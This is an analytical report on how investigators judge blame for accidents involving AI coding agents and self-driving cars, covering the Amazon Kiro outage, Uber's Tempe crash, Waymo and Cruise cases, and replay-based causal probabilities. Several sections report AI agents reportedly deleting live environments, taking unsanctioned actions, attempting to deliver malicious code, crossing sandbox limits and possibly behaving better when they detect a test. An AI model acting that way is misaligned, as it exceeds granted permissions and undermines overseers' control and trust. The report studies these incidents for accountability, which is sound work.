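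Johnston considered it pointless to blame an individual if a peer would probably have done the same. Replacing them with the peer would leave the next accident just as likely. The investigator should look at what led a competent person into the error, such as a misleading display, an impossible deadline or a control that was too easy to press. Somebody else may well be at fault for those conditions. Whether a peer would have done the same also doesn't change the causal finding, since the person's action can still be a but-for cause of the accident.

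If a peer would have acted differently, Reason checks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the difference before considering blame. These have fairly direct equivalents for an agent. The developer trained it, and the deployer selected it and decided how much to let it do unsupervised.

Deciding who counts as an agent's peer is harder. Another copy of the same model is a poor comparison because it has all the same weaknesses. Models from one company may share much of their training, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among models from different companies. Human peers can also share a bad habit, as the tug owners did, and then finding that they would have made the same choice shows only that the problem is common.

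### Amazon's defence of Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down in one of the company's 39 regions. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The *Financial Times* reported in February that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was responsible. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

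Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Engadget quotes Amazon as adding that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It neither confirmed nor denied the reported deletion in its own statement.

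The substitution test concerns what a competent peer would probably have done, so Amazon's claim that a person could have made the same error doesn't settle it. The claim is surely true, since anyone with the misconfigured role could presumably have deleted the environment. The role explains why the deletion was possible, and it may well have been necessary for the outage. But it doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete a live environment, if that is what happened, or show that an engineer with the same role and task would have chosen to.

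*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'*, a repost of the newspaper's article, adds that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is weak support unless Amazon has looked for such evidence, and Amazon published no comparison. The rate of mistakes this serious would also matter more than the rate of all mistakes.

Gizmodo responded that a person could have made the error but didn't. This is a fair reminder of who reportedly did the deleting, but it doesn't refute Amazon. No person attempted the task then, so we don't know how often people would get it wrong.

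Kiro and a human engineer would not have worked under the same conditions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports, from the newspaper's sources, that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but that their work did not go through the usual approval. An engineer who made the same decision might therefore have been stopped by a colleague. Amazon's claim is more plausible if we imagine the engineer working without a second person checking, as Kiro did, than if we imagine the usual approval process. In the second case, the approval step would explain the difference in outcome, even if the engineer's judgment were no better than Kiro's.

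Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. This suggests it thought a second person would help, though a careful company might add the check whatever the cause. If Amazon is right that an engineer would have done the same, the fault lies in its access controls rather than in Kiro. Amazon built the agent and also ran the system, so this defence protects its product's reputation more than its own. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

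### How the models compare

The best available comparisons are between models. In AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in 50.

That calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. AISI found that one agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents discovered and used them. Some runs also had the faulty prompt, and the published totals don't show whether both models received it equally often. The difference between the models is probably real, but we can't tell from these numbers how large it is.

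Simulations allow many more runs, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. Four models appear in both Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises and those of Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI.

| Model | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

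Mythos 5 did worst in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. But the two newest models took harmful actions in about a third of Anthropic's runs and almost none of AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and the AI system that ran its exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an expert told a court that "a competent model goes wrong 30 per cent of the time", that figure would reflect the design of Anthropic's test as much as the models' behaviour.

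The type of task matters too. Anthropic also gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, which was not unusual compared with the older models Opus 4.6 (56 per cent) and Sonnet 4.6 (70 per cent). Mythos 5.1 did not try in any run.

A low rate of harm doesn't necessarily show competence either. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercises, but when it stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle. Opus 5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. An investigator who uses GPT-5.5 as the comparator may credit it with good judgment when it only lacked the means.

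Neither organisation put people through the exercises, so none of these figures measures what a competent human would do. A professional security tester would probably do much better than Mythos 5, since testers work to an agreed scope and can go to prison for exceeding it. A tester whose target had vanished would probably also contact the organiser, whereas in Anthropic's original runs no human took part between the model's actions. Even a perfect human record would therefore partly reflect having someone to ask. Still, some human contestants might go out of scope when a challenge seems impossible, and knowing how often they do would be more informative than having another rate for a model.

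### Hindsight bias

Peers and experts who answer the substitution test usually know the outcome, which makes the harm look more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had learned the supposed outcome gave it a higher probability than those who hadn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

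Knowing the outcome can change people's verdicts. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a bridge operator to guard against winter floods. Twenty-four per cent of those who judged the decision in advance thought the city should pay, while 57 per cent of those who learned that it hadn't paid and that a flood had followed found it negligent.

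Knowing the outcome can also sway expert reviewers. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. A reviewer who had heard that the volume was empty would probably consider the PocketOS agent's guess less reckless.

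Researchers have tried several ways to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski gave some participants a judge's instruction warning them about hindsight, but it made no significant difference. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced the bias by asking neuropsychologists to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. People who struggle to think of ten ways that events might have gone differently seem to conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

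The more dependable approach is to hide the outcome from the people judging the agent's choice. This is hard in a trial, because the jury knows that someone has sued. It is much easier in an investigation, where the investigator can cut the log off just before the harmful action and ask a reviewer what the agent should do next.

### Running the test

An investigator can also give substitutes the task itself. Amazon could have done this for Kiro, since it has the records, the engineers and control over the systems. It would build a harmless copy of the environment, then give a group of engineers and a group of agents from different developers the same instructions, error messages, documentation and misconfigured role that Kiro had. None of them should know about the outage. It would be best to mix the task in with ordinary work, because an engineer who knows that this is an incident study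 will be unusually careful, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Substitutes who begin just before the deletion inherit all of the agent's earlier decisions, including any that led it into trouble, so this design tests a single decision. Starting substitutes at the beginning of the task tests the whole performance, but they may solve the task another way and never face the choice. It therefore makes sense to run both designs.

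Giving the engineers the same time limit as the agent isn't always fair, because an agent can read a long log in seconds and an engineer with only that long would be guessing. Amazon could give the engineers as much time as the job normally allows, and report how the results change when they have less. It should also test the engineers with and without the usual approval step, to separate their judgment from that of the colleague who approves their work.

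Before the test starts, the investigator has to write down which actions count as the same error and how often substitutes must make it to conclude that a competent actor would have made it too. Otherwise the investigator may be tempted to decide, after seeing the results, that deleting half the environment was a different kind of mistake. The graders should see only the commands, without any chain of thought or other sign of who sent them.

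The number of substitutes limits what the result can show. If none of 20 engineers deletes the environment, the true rate among such engineers could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would show that most engineers wouldn't have deleted it, but not that the deletion was extraordinary.

Amazon could then read the results together:

| Engineers | Other agents | Most likely problem |
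|---|---|---|
| Often delete | Often delete | The access controls and the environment |
| Rarely delete | Often delete | Letting any current agent do this job unsupervised |
| Rarely delete | Rarely delete | Kiro, its instructions or an unlucky run |
| Often delete | Rarely delete | Conditions that mislead people in particular |

Only the first row would fully support Amazon's statement. Running such an experiment for a single outage would be expensive, and few investigators have Amazon's access. Crash investigators rarely need to run one because they can use decades of measurements of how quickly drivers notice a hazard and brake.

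## How do crash investigators calculate what a competent driver would have done?

Automated driving has the most developed methods for comparing a machine with a competent person, for three reasons. First, physics rules out most of the things a driver might have done in the last seconds before a crash (a car travelling at 45 mph can't stop within ten metres), so an investigator can concentrate on whether earlier braking, harder braking or a swerve would have helped. Second, automated cars record their own speed and position and what their sensors detected around them. Third, regulators have defined a competent driver's reactions in numbers.

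### The driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision. An annex uses a simulation of "a competent and careful human driver" to divide dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. The system must avoid any collision that the simulated driver would have avoided. This is a minimum, since automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that people can't.

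The annex offers two simulated drivers. When a car in the next lane cuts in, the first one reacts in fixed steps:

1. The clock starts when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Anything less counts as ordinary wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

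The hypothetical driver brakes only if their car would otherwise reach the other car within two seconds. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres during the 1.15-second delay before the brakes take effect.

The second driver tries to anticipate a crash by continuously calculating how likely the two cars are to collide. It waits 0.75 seconds and then brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at up to 4 m/s² or, if a crash is imminent, harder at up to 6 m/s².

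### Do the simulated drivers behave like people?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes. They came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. In each near-crash, a car cut in front of a volunteer, who braked in time. The researchers removed the braking, kept the volunteer's car at a constant speed and let each simulated driver take over.

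| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median timing compared with the volunteer | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash. The first driver crashed in 3 of those 24, although real people had avoided a crash in all 24. In those three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the first driver always takes 1.15 seconds to react, however urgent the situation is. The second driver braked more than two seconds before the volunteer in five events, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

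An investigator who used the first driver as the standard could excuse an automated car for a crash that ordinary people would have avoided. With the second, a crash could look preventable because that driver would have started braking at a slight drift that a careful person would have ignored.

Olleja and colleagues acknowledge several biases in their sample. Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and nearly all the candidate events were near-crashes, in which the driver had reacted in time. They think the volunteers were about average or somewhat worse, so a careful driver should have braked earlier than the volunteers did. That strengthens the case against the first driver but weakens the case against the second, whose early braking may sometimes be what a careful person would do, although braking for a car two lanes away is still hard to defend.

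The second driver model's developers had tested it on everyday motorway traffic, which contains few emergencies. The best defence of the regulation is that it offers the two models only as sources from which "guidance can be taken". An investigator who uses either model should also treat it as guidance, and check whether the verdict changes if the modelled driver reacts faster or slower.

### Tempe: when did the pedestrian become visible?

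On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough data to work out whether a competent driver could have stopped.

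The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The SUV was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. Police determined that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or 9.0 m/s². Braking therefore takes 21.7 metres. With the UN driver's 1.15 seconds, the reaction takes another 22.8 metres, for a total of about 45.

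Whether the driver had 45 metres depends on when the woman counts as visible. The SUV's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. She appears on the dashboard camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, when the SUV was roughly 38 metres away, based on its recorded speeds.

| Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | If visible from 107 metres | If visible from 38 metres |
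|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 seconds | 45 metres | Stops in time | Hits her at about 24 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 51 metres | Stops in time | Hits her at about 35 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 71 metres | Stops in time | Hits her before braking |

A driver who noticed her from 107 metres could take more than four seconds to react and still stop. A driver who noticed her from 38 metres would have to react within 0.8 seconds, faster than the UN's competent driver. So whether the SUV stops in time depends on how far away the driver could see her, whichever reaction time experts choose.

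NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that people could see much further than the camera footage suggested. Four days after the crash, police drove the same SUV towards an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. The officer at the wheel saw her from 194 metres. This overstates how early an ordinary driver would have seen her, because the officer knew she would be there and was driving at 5 mph. But a driver who noticed her at little more than a third of that distance could have stopped even with the slowest reaction in the table.

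The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

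The formula is also stricter than necessary when the other person is moving, because slowing down can give them time to get clear. Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done had Uber not switched it off. Braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

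Uber's software had more warning than that, but it couldn't work out that the woman was crossing. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it stopped using her earlier positions. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Ignoring the time brakes take to build up, the same formula gives a required deceleration of about 8.4 m/s² to stop from there, which was more than the 7 m/s² Uber allowed the software to use but less than the 9 m/s² the car could achieve. Uber had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for a second in case of a false alarm. When the company later reran the crash with newer software, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

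An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system and the newer software therefore each offer a different counterfactual. The evidence for the operator is the strongest, since the other two rest on simulations by companies with an interest in the result. American law bars parties from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, so their experts have to do their own calculations.

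### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built a more flexible reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This driver never gets tired or distracted, so it is better than any real person over a whole journey (Waymo, 2022).

NIEON's reaction time depends on how quickly a danger becomes obvious. Suppose a driver is following another car and expects it to keep moving. If it brakes, the evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver accepts that a collision is coming. A trained annotator marks when the first surprising evidence appears and when the evidence is complete. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and Waymo's model uses a straight line:

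response time = α + β × ramp-up time.

Waymo's researchers estimated α and β from recordings of real drivers who were watching the road during crashes and near-crashes. Once NIEON responds, its deceleration reaches 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds, and it can also swerve.

This corrects the main fault that Olleja and colleagues found in the UN's first driver, but a person still has to decide when the surprising evidence began. That was the disputed point in Tempe, and an annotator who knows how the event ended may place the start too early. Someone also has to set α, which controls how strict the standard is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing α is like choosing a faster or slower percentile of the human population, so an investigator should set it before seeing the result.

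*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's software on real fatal crashes. The researchers began with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and the cars' recorders, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software and let it approach the scene in its usual way.

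In many cases the software's car was never in danger, or the software could do nothing, as when another car hit it from behind. That left 16 conflicts in which the software had to brake hard or swerve because of someone else's mistake.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The results show that an attentive person could have prevented many of these deaths. They are weaker evidence that Waymo's software is better than an attentive person, because the software prevented only two more crashes and all four researchers worked for Waymo. But Scanlon and colleagues report that the software reduced the injury risk more than NIEON did in all 16 cases.

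### Santa Monica: a fast reaction at the wrong speed?

NIEON also starts the conflict at the automated car's speed and position. Investigators can therefore use it to test whether a person would have reacted better, but not whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly.

This limitation matters in a current investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. The child had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The taxi was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries.

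According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo said that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, based on its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. It is at least plausible, because if both brake at about 8 m/s², the human would only have to brake about a quarter of a second later than the car to hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6.

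The same physics shows how much the approach speed mattered. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car travelling at 15.9 mph or less, braking just as hard from the same point, would have stopped before it reached the child. (A slower car would also have arrived later, so the two might never have met.)

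If a careful driver would have kept to 15 mph past a queue of parents at drop-off time, the collision was avoidable, however well the taxi reacted. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

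### Cruise: what would a person have noticed?

Sometimes the question is what a competent driver would have done after a collision, rather than how fast they would have braked before it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

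Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the collision. But the taxi then classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to respond by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi lost track of the woman and was wrong about its own location. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them.

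Exponent also compared the taxi with a human driver and concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024).

This is an expert judgment, and calculating a stopping distance or reaction time would not improve it. It is convincing because almost anyone who had just seen a person thrown towards their car, and then felt a bump, would stop and look. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for research on law and the internet, objected that Exponent was known for working with defendants and that the published analysis was heavily redacted. The first objection has little force here because Exponent's conclusion went against its client. The redactions are a bigger problem because they stop outsiders from checking the technical findings. Koopman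 (2024), an academic specialist in automated vehicle safety, was still able to reconstruct the events from this analysis and a longer report by Cruise's lawyers.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. An NHTSA document quotes Cruise's statement that, with the update, the taxi "would have remained stationary" that night. This claim is useful for assessing the repair, but it doesn't show what a competent driver would have done, and the finding that a person would have stopped doesn't depend on it.

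### Legal standards in Britain and at the UN

British law judges human drivers by the standard of "a competent and careful driver", and driving that falls below it is an offence. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words for self-driving vehicles, requiring the government to write safety principles under which they will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't specify what reaction times or braking rates would meet that standard. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

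A broad standard can cover a case like Santa Monica, where the car's speed may matter more than its reaction, but someone must then decide how to measure careful driving. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests focus too much on avoiding collisions. They propose a framework for assessing good driving in general, both in single scenarios and across a vehicle's overall behaviour.

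The UN forum behind Regulation 157 has also drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to document why their system is safe and submit to audits and tests. This can cover far more situations than three kinds of motorway emergency. The *Proposal for a Supplement to the original text* (2026), from the carmakers' association OICA, would change the existing rules by requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authorities. The authorities would then have 14 days to share information about the remedy in a common database.

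### Applying the methods to software agents

The most useful lesson from Tempe is to assess when a danger became visible separately from how good the response was. For an AI agent, a danger becomes visible when evidence of it first appears in the model's input. At PocketOS, an investigator with the full log could look for the first text that linked the volume to production, or that described deletion as permanent. If there was no such text, the investigator would need to ask whether a competent engineer would have looked for that information. The investigator could then repeat the analysis with earlier and later starting points, as in the Tempe table, to see whether the verdict changes.

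The stopping-distance calculation has no equivalent for AI agents. In driving, physics makes some collisions unavoidable for anyone. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of AI driving models, identifies these without simulating a human driver, by counting a collision as unavoidable if immediate braking at up to 8 m/s² couldn't prevent it. When the hazard was half a second ahead, 22 per cent of cases in one of its datasets and 28 per cent in the other were unavoidable. With more warning, none were. An agent that is about to send a command can nearly always refrain, so almost every harmful command is avoidable in this sense. Investigators still have to judge whether a competent actor would have seen a reason to stop, which makes most agent incidents more like the Cruise case than like Tempe.

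Agents also have many more options than the driver in the NIEON model, who can only brake, swerve left or swerve right. An agent with a login problem can ask the user, read the documentation, try another credential, write a script or give up, and several of these might be competent choices. There is no agreed model of how long a careful engineer investigates before acting, or of how much evidence is enough to make one stop.

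Researchers could build such a model only with records of people doing the same work. The American driving study supplied hundreds of near-crashes in which someone reacted in time, and Olleja and colleagues used them to show that a regulator's "competent" driver sometimes performed worse than ordinary drivers. Software companies could collect similar records of engineers who found an access key with too many permissions, or nearly deleted the wrong database, and stopped. Without such records, an expert can propose almost any standard for a competent engineer, and nobody can test whether real engineers meet it.

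NIEON uses a single response time for each situation, so it either avoids a crash or doesn't. Even a good comparator for an AI agent would give a different kind of answer, because a language model restored to the same point may act differently each time. Mythos 5.1, for example, did not go ahead with the PyPI upload in about 85 per cent of replays. An investigator then has to decide what that percentage implies about the one run that did the damage.

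## How do replay rates become a finding about one event?

In the PyPI replays, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 15 per cent. These rates would help anyone choosing between the two models. But a court considering the real upload would want to know whether that one event would have happened with the other model, and the rates don't directly establish that.

Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014), in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Researchers can measure what tends to follow from a cause by experiment. Finding the cause of an effect means starting from a harm that has already happened and working out whether a particular earlier event was responsible. Replays are experiments, so they measure the effects of causes.

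Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the gap with a lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor. More than three thousand women claimed that it had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in particular women. The court left the general claim open only for the highest dose, found no proof of causation in either of the two test cases, and ruled for the manufacturer, Pfizer. Even if everyone agrees that a woman took the drug and then developed diabetes, nobody can observe whether she would have developed it without the drug. Similarly, even a complete log of an agent incident doesn't record what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

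### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. It expresses the but-for test as a number. A plaintiff who must prove that causation is more likely than not must show that this probability exceeds one half.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much experiments can reveal about it. If harm follows at rate *p* under the actual condition and at rate *q* under the alternative, the probability of necessity (PN) must lie within these bounds:

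max(0, (*p* − *q*)/*p*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *q*)/*p*)

To see why, imagine 100 equally likely ways that chance could play out after the point where the replays start. Suppose the actual condition leads to harm in 80 of them and the alternative in 30. These rates, 0.8 and 0.3, are close to how often Mythos 5 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercises. Even if all 30 are among the 80, the alternative would have prevented the harm in the other 50, so PN is at least 50/80, or 0.625. The alternative avoids harm in only 70 of the 100 ways, so PN is at most 70/80, or 0.875. The whole range is above one half, so the plaintiff should win on causation.

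Now suppose the rates are 0.6 under the actual condition and 0.4 under the alternative. If all 40 harmful ways under the alternative are among the 60 under the actual condition, the alternative would have helped in only 20 of the 60, and PN is 0.33. But the 60 ways in which the alternative avoids harm could be exactly the 60 in which the actual condition led to harm, and PN would then be 1. The alternative clearly reduces the risk, but a range from 0.33 to 1 is too wide to determine whether it would have prevented the harm in this event.

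For the PyPI upload, the replay rates of 77 and 15 per cent give a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 0.81. If those rates are right, Mythos 5.1 would probably not have gone ahead at that point. The replays covered only one turn, so they don't rule out that it would have gone ahead later.

Tian and Pearl's simple bounds assume that nothing else distorts the comparison. A drug study can violate this assumption because people who take a medicine may already be sicker than people who don't. Replays avoid this problem because the investigator imposes each condition on the same restored state. But the rates must still apply to the original run. If the provider has since changed the model, the investigator is testing a different model from the one that ran originally.

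### Why the bounds stay wide

The width of the bounds comes from not knowing how chance events would have turned out in the alternative run. Each replay happens under only one condition, so we can use replays to estimate *p* and *q*, but not how many cases would be harmful under both conditions.

Dawid and Musio describe one model in which random events in the alternative world are independent of those in the real run. If everything else is the same, PN is then 1 − *q*. The table compares this with the two extremes.

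| Luck in the real and alternative runs | PN for rates of 0.8 and 0.3 | PN for rates of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| Independent | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| As different as possible | 0.875 | 1 |

With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, an expert who assumes independent luck would support the plaintiff, and an expert who assumes similar luck would support the defendant. Running more replays wouldn't settle their disagreement, since they could already agree on the result of every replay.

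Independence may seem a natural assumption for a language model that picks its words at random, but other chance events, such as whether a colleague was at their desk to see a warning, would presumably have been the same whatever the agent did. Dawid and Musio think the choice of what to hold constant is a matter of imagination rather than science. They give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had revealed the dangers of smoking earlier, people would have lived longer, and their healthcare might have cost more. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people who were healthier but died at the same age.

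The ambiguity disappears when the actual condition always leads to harm, because if *p* is 1, both bounds equal 1 − *q*. At PocketOS, the delete command was certain to delete the volume, so an investigator would only need to know how often the volume would have been lost under the chosen alternative. Anthropic's test of the scope reminder also meets this condition, because Mythos 5 never stopped without one. With a reminder just before the decision, it still went ahead in 10 per cent of replays, so PN for the missing reminder is 0.9. With a reminder three turns earlier, it went ahead in 60 per cent, so PN is 0.4. Both figures ignore sampling error and the lack of a placebo. A missing reminder was therefore probably a but-for cause if it was due just before the decision, but probably not if it was due three turns earlier.

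Details in the log can also narrow the bounds, sometimes more than thousands of extra replays would. Suppose the login server times out at random in a fifth of replays, whatever the agent does. With a timeout, the harm rates are 1.0 under the actual condition and 0.2 under the alternative. Without one, they are 0.5 and 0.45. The overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.4. But if the log shows a timeout, PN is 0.8, and if it shows none, PN could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

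Sometimes the whole effect passes through an intermediate step that investigators can measure in replays but can't see in the incident's log. Dawid and Musio report that measuring this step can lower the upper bound but never raises the lower one, so it can only help the defendant.

### Reusing the same random draws

Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to reuse the original run's random numbers in the alternative run. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a method for this, with medical treatment as their main example. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of picking at random from a list of options. The software draws a random number for each option from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of that option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Over many draws, this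 picks each option about as often as its probability implies. To generate a counterfactual, the researcher keeps the random numbers, changes the probabilities and picks again.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied this to two small open-weight models. Their software saves the state of the random-number generator at every token, since a seed alone doesn't record the position in the random stream. If nobody saved the random numbers, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give a method for sampling ones that could have produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that uses the idea to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

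The method keeps the original choice unless the change makes some other option relatively more likely. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model picks token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a change to the text raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the model is certain to pick A again.

For a single choice between a harmful and a safe option, this always selects the lower bound. Suppose an agent either deletes a volume, with probability *p*, or asks the user. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the random numbers for deleting and asking, the agent deletes when

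log *p* + *G*₁ > log(1 − *p*) + *G*₂,

which is the same as

*G*₂ − *G*₁ < log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

A better prompt that lowers the probability of deletion to *q* lowers the threshold on the right but does not change the random numbers. Any draw that leads to deletion with the better prompt would therefore also have done so with the original one. The harmful cases overlap as much as possible, so PN is (*p* − *q*)/*p*. For rates of 0.6 and 0.4, PN is one third, and the defendant wins because that is less than one half.

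Tian and Pearl get the same figure by assuming monotonicity, which here means the original prompt never prevents a deletion that the better prompt would have led to. Oberst and Sontag prove that their method implies monotonicity whenever there are two conditions and two outcomes. They acknowledge that no data could distinguish the Gumbel mechanism from others that produce the same rates.

A different sampling mechanism can change the result. Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1 and assigns each option part of that range in alphabetical order. With the original prompt, "delete" covers 0 to 0.6 and "pause" covers 0.6 to 1. With the better prompt, the model happens to call the harmful option "wipe", so "pause" covers 0 to 0.6 and "wipe" covers 0.6 to 1. Every number that led to deletion now leads to a pause, so PN is 1. The plaintiff now wins, even though the rates are the same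 as before and the draw is still reused.

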